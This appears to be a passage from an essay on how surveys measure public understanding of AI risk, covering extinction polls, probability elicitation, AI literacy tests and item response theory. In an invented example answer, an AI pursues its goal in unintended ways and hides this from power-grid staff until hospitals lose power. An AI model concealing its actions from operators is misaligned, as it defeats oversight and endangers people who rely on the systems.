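The British figures suggest that people are more likely to cite AI as a cause of extinction when it is named for them. YouGov (2023) found that 17% picked it from a list, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. The real difference is probably larger, because almost everyone in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while people choosing from the list averaged about two. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of the unprompted answers and 8% or 9% of the choices from the list. Rethink Priorities suggested that AI may not occur to people as a cause of extinction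 but seem plausible once mentioned, or that people may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which is less of a worry when it is already on the list.

In America, however, fewer people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted a few months later. The two samples were very different, so we can't conclude from this that listing AI as an option lowers the share of people who give it as an answer.

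Having to choose is probably the bigger influence, since even a list that names AI gets nowhere near 73%. Voters also have to choose when a pollster asks for their priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both. That is close to the 1.6% expected if the two answers were unrelated. Most voters who prioritized AI apparently had some other reason. Still, "don't care" goes too far, since a voter can care a good deal about their third issue.

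### What "AI" brings to mind

People who answer a question about AI may not have the same technology in mind. For Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 5,119 adults said in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Pew coded the verbatim answers:

| First technology that came to mind | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, including named brands | 29% |
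| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology in general | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

The remaining 39% presumably gave rarer answers or none. Chatbots run on large language models, so a coder could reasonably have merged the two categories and reported 35%. Pew had asked for a technology, but 4% of people gave a negative opinion anyway.

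The 8% included people who named *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. More than 8% of Americans may get their idea of AI from films, and the 29% don't necessarily have a more accurate one. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, and a fan of *2001* might have thought hard about machines that deceive their operators. First associations are more useful for interpreting other polls, because people who picture a homework helper are in effect answering a different question from people who picture a killer robot when both are asked, "How concerned are you about AI?"

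What British people first thought of when they considered AI hardly changed during a year of alarming headlines. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that, in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, 18% first thought of risks to human survival and 50% of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The survival figure had been 17% earlier that year. Heavy coverage may lead more people to list AI as a danger without changing what they mainly associate it with.

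### Reasons for disagreeing

Asking people "why?" gives them more room to explain their views than lists and first associations, which leave almost none. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The think tank behind the British survey asked 1,101 Americans on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and had them explain their answer in their own words. It formally coded only the comments of the 342 who disagreed, and a comment could fall under several themes.

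| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason doesn't reveal much about understanding. The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which encouraged people to argue about the order, and someone who accepted every argument about AI could still put nuclear war first. "Not yet" is harder to judge. Many people seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it now. That follows only if AI won't become capable of it soon, or if there will be time to react when it does. Some may have believed both without writing it down.

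Other comments contained mistakes that a coder can check. Some people wrote that an AI would always be under human control because it can only do what its makers have programmed it to do, which is wrong about systems that learn their behaviour from data. At most about 14% of those who disagreed made a mistake about control, capability or physical bodies, and that figure assumes that every comment on those subjects was mistaken and that nobody gave two of those reasons. Others may have had the same misconceptions without mentioning them.

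The researchers found comments from people who agreed with the statement generally less informative, since many just repeated that AI was a risk. They didn't code these comments, however, and without scoring both sides by the same rules, we can't know which side understood the subject better.

The researchers also warned that stated reasons may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they hold a view, and when asked, they may come up with a reason to explain it. They may also have several reasons, in which case rebutting the one they wrote down would not change their view. This is a serious problem for a campaigner who wants to know which argument would persuade people, but it matters less for measuring understanding. A person who writes that AI can only follow its programming has revealed a belief about AI, whether or not that belief is why they disagreed.

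### Scoring an explanation

A survey could ask for the mechanism directly: "Describe one way AI could seriously harm many people. What would happen, step by step?" Here are two invented answers from respondents who both ticked "very concerned".

- **Answer A:** "It will take over and kill us all. It gets smarter every day and the people in charge don't care. Terrifying."
- **Answer B:** "Companies train AI to reach a goal and it can learn to do it in a way nobody wanted. If it was running the power grid and hid that from the staff, they might only find out when the hospitals lost power."

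A simple scheme gives one point for each part of the explanation:

| Part of the explanation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI, or someone using it, does | 0 | 1 |
| Why that would happen | 0 | 1 |
| How it leads to the harm | 0 | 1 |
| Why people might not stop it in time | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4 |

Answer A gets its point for "the people in charge don't care", which at least gives a reason why nobody would step in. "Take over" earns nothing because it names an outcome without saying how it would happen. The scheme gives no marks for expressing fear or for describing the harm as likely or terrible. A calm person could write Answer B, add that the staff would probably notice in time, and still score 4, while a calm person who wrote "just unplug it" would score 0. A clear account of criminals using AI for fraud could also earn full marks, since the question is not only about extinction.

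Two coders should score each answer separately, without seeing how worried the respondent was. The percentage of answers they agree on can overstate how reliable the scoring is, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose each coder awards a particular point to 20% of answers, and they agree on 84% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. That is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so the coders probably need clearer rules.

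The scheme would favour people who write easily and are patient enough to type several sentences. An interviewer could reduce that advantage by following up short answers with "How would that happen?" Online respondents could have a chatbot write their answers. Someone who had memorised Answer B from a video would also score as well as someone who had worked it out, so a survey would also need questions with right answers about the facts behind the story.

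## Asking people for the probability of disaster

Asking for a number seems to avoid several problems with worry ratings. A figure such as 2% means the same to everyone who understands percentages, unlike "somewhat concerned", which can mean almost anything. Asking for a number should also separate how likely people think a disaster is from how much they dread it. Researchers can also check whether the numbers are logically consistent without knowing what will happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% from AI but 3% from any cause has made a mistake, because the second figure should include the first.

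Experienced forecasters are more accurate with numbers than with words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) used forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that using words, or a scale with too few categories, made forecasts less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, said precision helped most with very rare events. But those forecasters had practice and soon found out whether they were right.

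The task is much harder for someone answering a survey. To estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, a person has to judge whether anyone will build an AI capable of it, whether the AI would attack or neglect humanity, whether people would fail to stop it, and whether it would leave no survivors. If each step has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of extinction is about 6%, but if each has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Few people do that multiplication in the time a survey allows, and they get little practice in daily life at telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

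### Two answers from the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, tested how changing the question affects people's answers. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-run predictions. It also asked 912 college graduates on Prolific the main questions. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

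Ezra Karger, who led the research, described the next step in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute went back to the same group and showed them about ten events with their probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a random American newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

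| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With the second method, the typical respondent thought human extinction was less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president, although nothing had happened in the world to justify such a change.

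The median AI risk estimate changed little as a share of the median total risk estimate, from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. People may therefore have some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even if they can't give a probability for any of them. The evidence is weak, because dividing one median by another is crude and the risk from AI has to be smaller than the total risk.

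A median also doesn't show how high the estimates above it are. A median of 2% is compatible with the poll in which 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, because half of a sample can give any number above the median without changing it.

### Why the answers fell

The percentage scale may have made the first answers too high. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%, because 1 is the smallest whole number above zero, but would have had to type 0.0000033% to match the later median for AI. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and, when asked for a number, put the chance at about 15%.

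Alternatively, the examples may have made the second answers too low through anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. When the institute removed the rarest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly wrong about probabilities or just wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they just wanted to say it was very low, they had a fairly steady opinion ("very unlikely") but no specific probability in mind.

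Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one case, but she used the example as information and her estimate became more accurate.

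A third explanation is that many of the answers were non-attitudes both times, built from whatever numbers the question supplied.

The "1 in X" format also causes problems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger chance than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. Some respondents may therefore have given a larger X when they meant a higher risk. The medians were still in the right order, with disaster from AI rated less likely than disaster from all causes combined.

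### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two surveys can't settle this, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Everyone also answered the percentage question first, and some may have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answer was too high.

A better experiment would assign people at random to one of six versions and ask each person only once:

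| | No examples | Common events as examples | Rare events as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Like the first survey | New | New |
| 1 in X | New | New | Like the second survey |

The common events could include rolling a five (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). If the format explains the fall, all three medians in the bottom row should be low. If anchoring on rare events explains it, both medians in the right-hand column should be low. If only the bottom-right median is low, the fall depends on both the rare examples and a convenient way to write a tiny number.

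Asking the same people the same version of the question a month later would test for non-attitudes. The experiment should also ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, to find out which version produces the most accurate answers.

The institute has planned similar work. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) proposed asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probabilities. A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking gave more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold.

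The institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters either. The wording would probably affect their answers less, since most had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But wording does affect AI experts' forecasts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some AI researchers gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave its probability by a certain year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but they produced different forecasts, which the study averaged.

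### What forecasters and the public say now

In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The public's 2% fell between them, but the second survey is a good reason not to take this agreement seriously.

Those figures date from before ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Many of the public members were keen participants in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These numbers don't replace the 3%,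 because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than killing everyone.

The same survey asked all three groups about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

| Event | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 2% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Major AI harm event by 2050 (2026 panel) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

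Superforecasters gave the lowest estimate for extinction and the highest for the smaller disaster, so neither "calm" nor "worried" describes them well. The public thought the smaller disaster much less likely than the experts did, which is evidence against the idea that people are simply more frightened of AI than specialists are.

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts and superforecasters are. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public also expected slower progress, with a median year of 2037 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who expect weaker AI may see fewer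 ways for it to cause a disaster and still dislike its effects on jobs and friendships.

Short-run forecasts like these can be checked against what happens. The public's median forecast was that AI would manage three-hour tasks at the same success rate by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had reported a model that passed three hours. Experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours) gave only slightly higher forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress, though both were more accurate than the educated public. Because the two groups were about equally accurate, the results don't show which is right about extinction.

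### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even experts' estimates should carry no weight in government decisions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones. Extinction from AI has no comparable record and no reliable theory, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a government owes people a better explanation for restricting their freedom than a forecaster's hunch.

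The tournament's results give them some support. After months of debate, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the risk from AI at exactly zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not settle which forecasters to trust, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated estimates of small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one scored higher, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence.

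That number depends on the set-up. If both forecasters predict the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts. Only 1% of those events have true chances below 1%, and the other 99% don't help distinguish the forecasters, who agree on them. A test using only rare events would therefore need about 1,000 forecasts, which is large but feasible. It could show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not that skill at estimating lightning deaths carries over to AI, so the objection about missing precedents still applies.

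The tournament had participants predict one another's forecasts as another substitute for accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put total extinction risk at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps people who understand their opponents' arguments end up less worried. But people with unusual views, which can still be correct, may also be bad at guessing what others think.

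Forecasters reply that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. Karger points out that holding a congressional hearing on extinction from AI already implies that the risk is big enough to matter, and that an explicit number lets people say where they disagree. He compares collecting these numbers to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s, although inflation forecasts can be checked against figures published every month. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) argue, in a reply to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, that a policy of precaution also rests on unstated probabilities. They concede that it is unclear how far training improves judgements of rare events.

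The forecasters are right that some judgement of likelihood is unavoidable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, presumably because they think one very unlikely. But nobody has to choose between 0.38% and 3% to judge that AI deserves more attention than aliens, and a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures is weakly justified.

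The public's estimates are far less stable than that. The same group of people put the chance of extinction from AI at both 2% and 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world. A 1-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270 expected deaths, a hundredth of the number expected from lightning if the chance of being killed by it is 1 in 300,000.

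## Tests of knowledge, and why self-ratings cannot replace them

Knowledge should be the easiest part of understanding to measure, because questions about how AI works have right answers. A person's worry can't be marked right or wrong, and a probability of extinction can't yet be either. But most of the instruments researchers use to measure "AI literacy" collect only self-rated AI literacy, which is how much a person says they know about AI.

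### Two instruments with the same name

The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale (AILS) is the popular 12-item scale that Tolsdorf and colleagues discarded after their pilot study. People mark how far they agree with each statement, from 1 to 7. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, gave it to 400 students in southwest China. Its four parts cover awareness, usage, evaluation and ethics, with statements such as these:

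- "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices" (awareness)
- "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency" (usage)
- "I always comply with ethical principles when using AI applications or products" (ethics)

Someone who can tell smart devices from ordinary ones gets the same score as someone who wrongly believes they can. The ethics statement doesn't measure knowledge, since a person who understood AI well but used it for fraud would lose points by answering honestly.

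A knowledge test consists of questions with right and wrong answers. In *What do university students know about Artificial Intelligence?*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and Nerdel (2023) developed one with 31 multiple-choice questions and validated it on 1,286 students in Germany. One question is "What makes AI intelligent?" The right answer is presumably that it "acts rationally to achieve a particular goal as well as possible". The wrong answers are that AI has an artificial brain, that it can walk and talk, and that it is at least as intelligent as a human. A person can feel sure of their answer and still be wrong, which can't happen on the AILS.

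### People who took both

Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, gave 300 adults the German test in early 2024. Just before the test, participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that they had a solid understanding of AI. Their self-ratings and test scores correlated at only 0.12. At that correlation, a person in the upper half of the self-ratings has about a 54% chance of being in the upper half on the test, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

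Measurement error accounts for some of the weakness of the correlation, because a single rating is a crude measure and multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. Reliability, a number from 0 to 1, describes how free a score is from this kind of error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.6 (an invented figure), the correlation without measurement error would be 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 0.2, which is still low.

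The self-rating correlated much more strongly, at 0.61, with a scale of how much people like to explore new technology. The knowledge test correlated with that scale at only 0.15. The self-rating therefore has poor discriminant validity as a measure of knowledge, and it seems mostly to have measured how much people enjoy new technology.

Self-ratings can also put whole groups in the wrong order. *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students* (Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025) reports results from an updated version of the test, taken by 1,465 students in Germany, the UK and the US. The German students scored highest on the test but lowest on a self-rating scale, which included the statement "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI." Perhaps they were comparing themselves with classmates who also knew a lot. More of them had also taken a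 course on AI (26.5%, against 15.8% in the UK and 14.0% in the US), which may have made them more aware of how much they didn't know.

Neither study measured how much people overestimate their knowledge, if at all, and it can't be worked out from the scales. The German adults rated themselves 2.94 out of 6 on average, which is below the midpoint, so the typical person did not claim a solid understanding. Their average test score was 41%, but nobody knows what test score a rating of 2.94 should correspond to, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Researchers could instead ask people right after the test how many of the 31 questions they think they answered correctly. Someone who says 20 but got 13 right has overestimated by 7.

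Asking people how much they have heard about AI may work better than asking how much they understand. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 47% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI got full marks on a six-question test, compared with 4% of those who had heard nothing. But 13% of those who had heard a lot got two or fewer right, so asking about exposure can't replace a test either.

### Checking that a test works

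The first check is content validity, or whether the questions cover the subject. The German test and an American one for teachers both started from a 2020 list of 17 AI competencies by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, who drew on 150 sources. Four experts then reviewed the teachers' test and said whether each question measured how AI works, what AI can do, or AI ethics (Ding, Kim and Allday, 2024, *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals*). Their ratings produced an index of 0.92, above the required 0.75. This shows that the questions belonged to the topics the researchers had chosen, but not that the list of topics was complete. Only one of the 17 competencies is about ethics.

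The answer key needs checking too. Ding and colleagues count the statement "All human jobs will be replaced by AI in the future" as false. It may well be false, but it is a forecast, so nobody can look up the answer. A teacher who is very worried about jobs could lose a point because of that worry. If a researcher later used the test to find out whether people who know more about AI worry less, this question would make that pattern more likely to appear.

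An earlier version of the same test treated the claim that AI always requires human decision-making as true. Someone who knew about AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own could reasonably disagree. Hornberger and colleagues tried to keep their questions from becoming outdated in this way, and revised 12 of them after ChatGPT came out.

Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. On the three-country test, students got 15 of 30 questions right on average. Each question had four options, so guessing every answer would give about 7.5. A student who knew 10 answers and guessed the other 20 would get 10 + 20 × 0.25 = 15 on average, so the average student probably knew about a third of the answers. On one question about human influence on AI, only 27% chose the right answer, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing.

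Researchers usually estimate a test's reliability from how consistently people perform across its questions. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic for this, was 0.74 for the three-country test. That is good enough to compare large groups but gives only a rough measure of one person's knowledge. It implies a typical error of about 2.5 questions, so a student who scored 15 might easily have scored 12 or 18 on an equally hard test.

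The AILS, a self-rating scale, had an alpha of 0.90 in the study by Wu and colleagues, higher than the knowledge test's. This doesn't make it a better measure of knowledge, because alpha only measures consistency. A person who is confident about AI will agree with most of the 12 statements, whatever they know. In the same study, AILS scores correlated at 0.52 with students' belief in their ability to use AI, as one would expect if both scales partly measure confidence.

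Long tests are hard to fit into an opinion survey, so the team behind the German test also made a ten-question version that takes less than five minutes. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues report an alpha of 0.61 for the short version in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* and recommend using it only to assess groups, not individuals. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with those on the long version. That correlation is slightly inflated because the ten questions are also part of the long test, so a lucky guess on one of them raises both scores.

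A question should be equally hard for people who know the same amount but belong to different groups. On the three-country test, a question about ethical principles was easier for British and American students than for equally able Germans, and one about how AI represents knowledge was easier for Germans. The researchers dropped both questions. They found no such differences between men and women.

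### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead estimates how each question behaves, and then uses those estimates to score people. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability. The average person in the group has an ability of 0, and a person with an ability of 1 knows more than about 84% of the group. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates people who know more from people who know less.

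Ding and colleagues fitted this model to the answers of 186 teachers and trainee teachers. One false statement was that AI algorithms can figure out all your messy data. It had a difficulty (b) of 0.54 and a discrimination of 1.64. For an average teacher, θ − b is −0.54, and multiplying by 1.64 gives −0.89. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^0.89), or about 29%.

| Teacher's ability (θ) | Chance of a correct answer |
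|---|---|
| −1 | 7% |
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.54 | 50% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 | 92% |

This question is useful because teachers who know more about AI are much more likely to answer it correctly. Overall, 35% got it right. People who are guessing on a true-or-false question should get about 50%, so 35% means that many teachers held a mistaken belief about what AI can do with bad data.

The same numbers can also help identify a bad question. The test included the true statement that self-driving cars are a type of narrow AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task, and 91% of the teachers correctly marked it as true. But the published difficulty of 4.92 and discrimination of 0.49 would give an average teacher only an 8% chance of getting it right. With a discrimination of −0.49, the formula gives 92%, so a minus sign is probably missing. If so, teachers who did better on the rest of the test did slightly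 worse on this statement, and it should not count towards their score.

Similarly, only 6% of the teachers correctly rejected the statement that voice assistants such as Siri are examples of general AI, which means AI able to do almost any intellectual task. Most teachers probably didn't know the technical meanings of "narrow" and "general" and agreed with both statements because they sounded right.

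Hornberger and colleagues added a third parameter for guessing and set it at 25%, so even a student who knew nothing would have a one-in-four chance of answering each question correctly. If the messy-data question had four options, the same adjustment would raise an average teacher's chance from 29% to about 47% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.29).

Item response theory would be especially helpful for tracking public knowledge of AI over many years. Pollsters could replace outdated questions and still put everyone's scores on one scale, as long as some questions stayed the same. But a question can fit the model well without being relevant. For example, a question about who founded OpenAI might separate people very well but have nothing to do with risk.

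### National tests

The people who took these tests were mostly students and teachers. Surveys of the whole population have room for only a few questions. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports the answers of 11,004 American adults to six questions about where people meet AI in daily life. Each question listed one use of AI, three wrong answers and a "not sure" option.

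| Use of AI | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations based on past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Sorting email as spam | 51% |

The average score was 3.7 out of six. About 30% got all six right, and 31% got two or fewer. Pew Research Center also checked the six questions with a factor analysis and the two-parameter model, which few pollsters do.

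Men did better than women (38% got full marks, against 23%), but on every question women were more likely to choose "not sure". That can lower a score without any difference in knowledge. Someone who recognises three of the uses scores 3 if they answer "not sure" to the rest, but 3.75 on average if they guess. So part of the gap may come from men's greater willingness to guess.

The Pew test measures whether people can recognise AI, which is a very small part of understanding its risks. A person can know that a spam filter uses AI without being able to say how the filter could go wrong. The interviews also took place about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, just before most people's idea of AI changed.

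Pew asked nine questions about digital technology the following May. According to Brewminate's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech*, the median score was five, and 4% of the 5,101 adults got all nine right. Many more people knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter than understood the technology behind ChatGPT. The total score gives one point for each, so it is a weak measure of what people know about AI.

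In a newer survey, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research looked more closely at how people think chatbots work. They questioned 2,301 adults in August 2025 and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed the answers. One question was about what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| What the AI is doing | Share of US adults |
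|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing the next words from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Most people were not guessing blindly, even though the 28% who answered correctly is barely more than the 25% expected from blind guessing. Blind guessers would pick each option equally often, and only 6% of people picked the human in the background. So at most about 24% were guessing, 6% on each option. That leaves at least 22% who had some reason to choose the right answer and at least 39% who had some reason to choose the database.

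People did better on simpler questions. Some 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, and 51% knew that AI can make things up. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules. Regular users did no better than everyone else on the question about prompts (27% were right, and 44% chose the database).

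The wording is imperfect because many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so a person who has watched one list its sources has some reason to think it looks things up. People who know how a language model works may also reject the word "guessing" as too dismissive.

### What the database mistake means for judging risk

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The developers can retrain the model or add a filter, but a slightly different question may still bring out the same mistake. Someone who wrongly believes the chatbot looks up answers in a database would expect the company to find the bad entry and correct it permanently, while someone who wrongly believes it follows a script would think an employee wrote the advice.

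Either belief also makes it hard to follow the argument that an AI could behave in ways its developers never intended, because a database, for example, contains what people put into it. To understand why loss of control is possible, a person has to know that training shapes a model's behaviour without anyone writing it line by line.

Mishra plausibly suggests that people who picture a chatbot as a database are likely to trust it too much, but people can know that AI makes things up without understanding how it works. Among adults, 51% knew that it does and only 28% chose the right mechanism, so at least 23% knew about the problem without identifying the mechanism. They have the warning they need as users, even if they can't explain why AI makes things up.

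Being wrong about how chatbots work doesn't show that a person rates the danger too high or too low. An office worker who thinks chatbots use a database may still predict correctly that one will take over half of the office's work. Someone who has learned that a chatbot predicts the next word may reason badly from that fact and decide that it is only a fancy autocomplete and can't do much harm, although a system that works this way can still write malicious code.

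### Instruments closer to risk

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* comes much closer to testing whether people understand what can go wrong. Its 960 American participants each read one of 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks it for African countries that start with K. In another, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for recipes. Each scenario illustrates one of 12 "failure modes", recurring ways generative AI breaks down, such as hallucination, poor data and malicious use.

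Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, but they often missed failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting or using data in harmful ways. The study concludes that a person can be good at using AI but know little about how its makers can cause harm. This may be too harsh, because a scenario about a conversation draws attention to the conversation, and a person who didn't mention data collection may know about it but think it matters less.

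The answer key is also less firm than in an ordinary test. Eight experts in responsible AI judged which failure each scenario illustrated. After reviewing their judgements, the researchers moved two scenarios to a different category and listed additional plausible failures for four others. These changes were sensible, since real accidents often have several causes, but they mean that a quarter of the scenarios had no simple answer at first. The question of who should deal with the risks had no right answer, and many participants named users and the public as well as governments and companies.

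*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* compares two ways of asking about the same risks. In it, 139 students, mostly in computing, rated their concern about twelve named dangers. They also rated the risk of ten AI products, which were described without any mention of what might go wrong. For example, a platform that ranks job applicants represented bias, and a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits represented privacy. The students were clearly more concerned about the named dangers than about the products. Those specialising in AI were more concerned than the others about the named dangers, but they saw less risk in the products and were more willing to use them. The paper calls this "risk underappreciation".

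This could mean that the students did not recognise the risks when nobody named them, which would be an important finding about understanding. But a student who gave the hiring platform a 2 out of 5 may have thought of bias straight away and judged that the platform was still fairer than a tired human recruiter. The two questions also differ in scope, because concern about bias covers every use of AI, including the worst, while the rating covers one product that also has benefits. A better test would have students write down what could go wrong with the hiring platform before they rated it. Anyone who wrote about bias and then gave a low rating would have recognised the risk but judged it to be small.

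Neither study produced a score for how well a person understands AI risk. The knowledge tests produce scores, but none properly covers misuse, loss of control or safety testing. The German test comes closest, with topics that include ethical and legal challenges and one question about the risks of AI. In the three-country study, 62% of students answered that question correctly, and their answers to it correlated more strongly with the total score than their answers to any other question. People who know about the risks may therefore also tend to know about the technology, although one question is weak evidence. The teachers' test has a question about ethical problems from inappropriate use, with discrimination and lack of privacy among the options, but nothing about criminals using AI.

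The scenario instruments have gaps too. Malicious use is one of the 12 failure modes, but the scenarios come from publicly reported incidents, so they exclude any disaster that hasn't happened yet. In the student study, misuse was among the named dangers, but no product represented it.

### Three questions that could fill the gap

The questions below are invented, and each would also need an "I don't know" option. The first is about misuse.

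*A company trains an AI model to refuse to help with hacking. It then lets anyone download the whole model. What can a criminal who downloads it do?*

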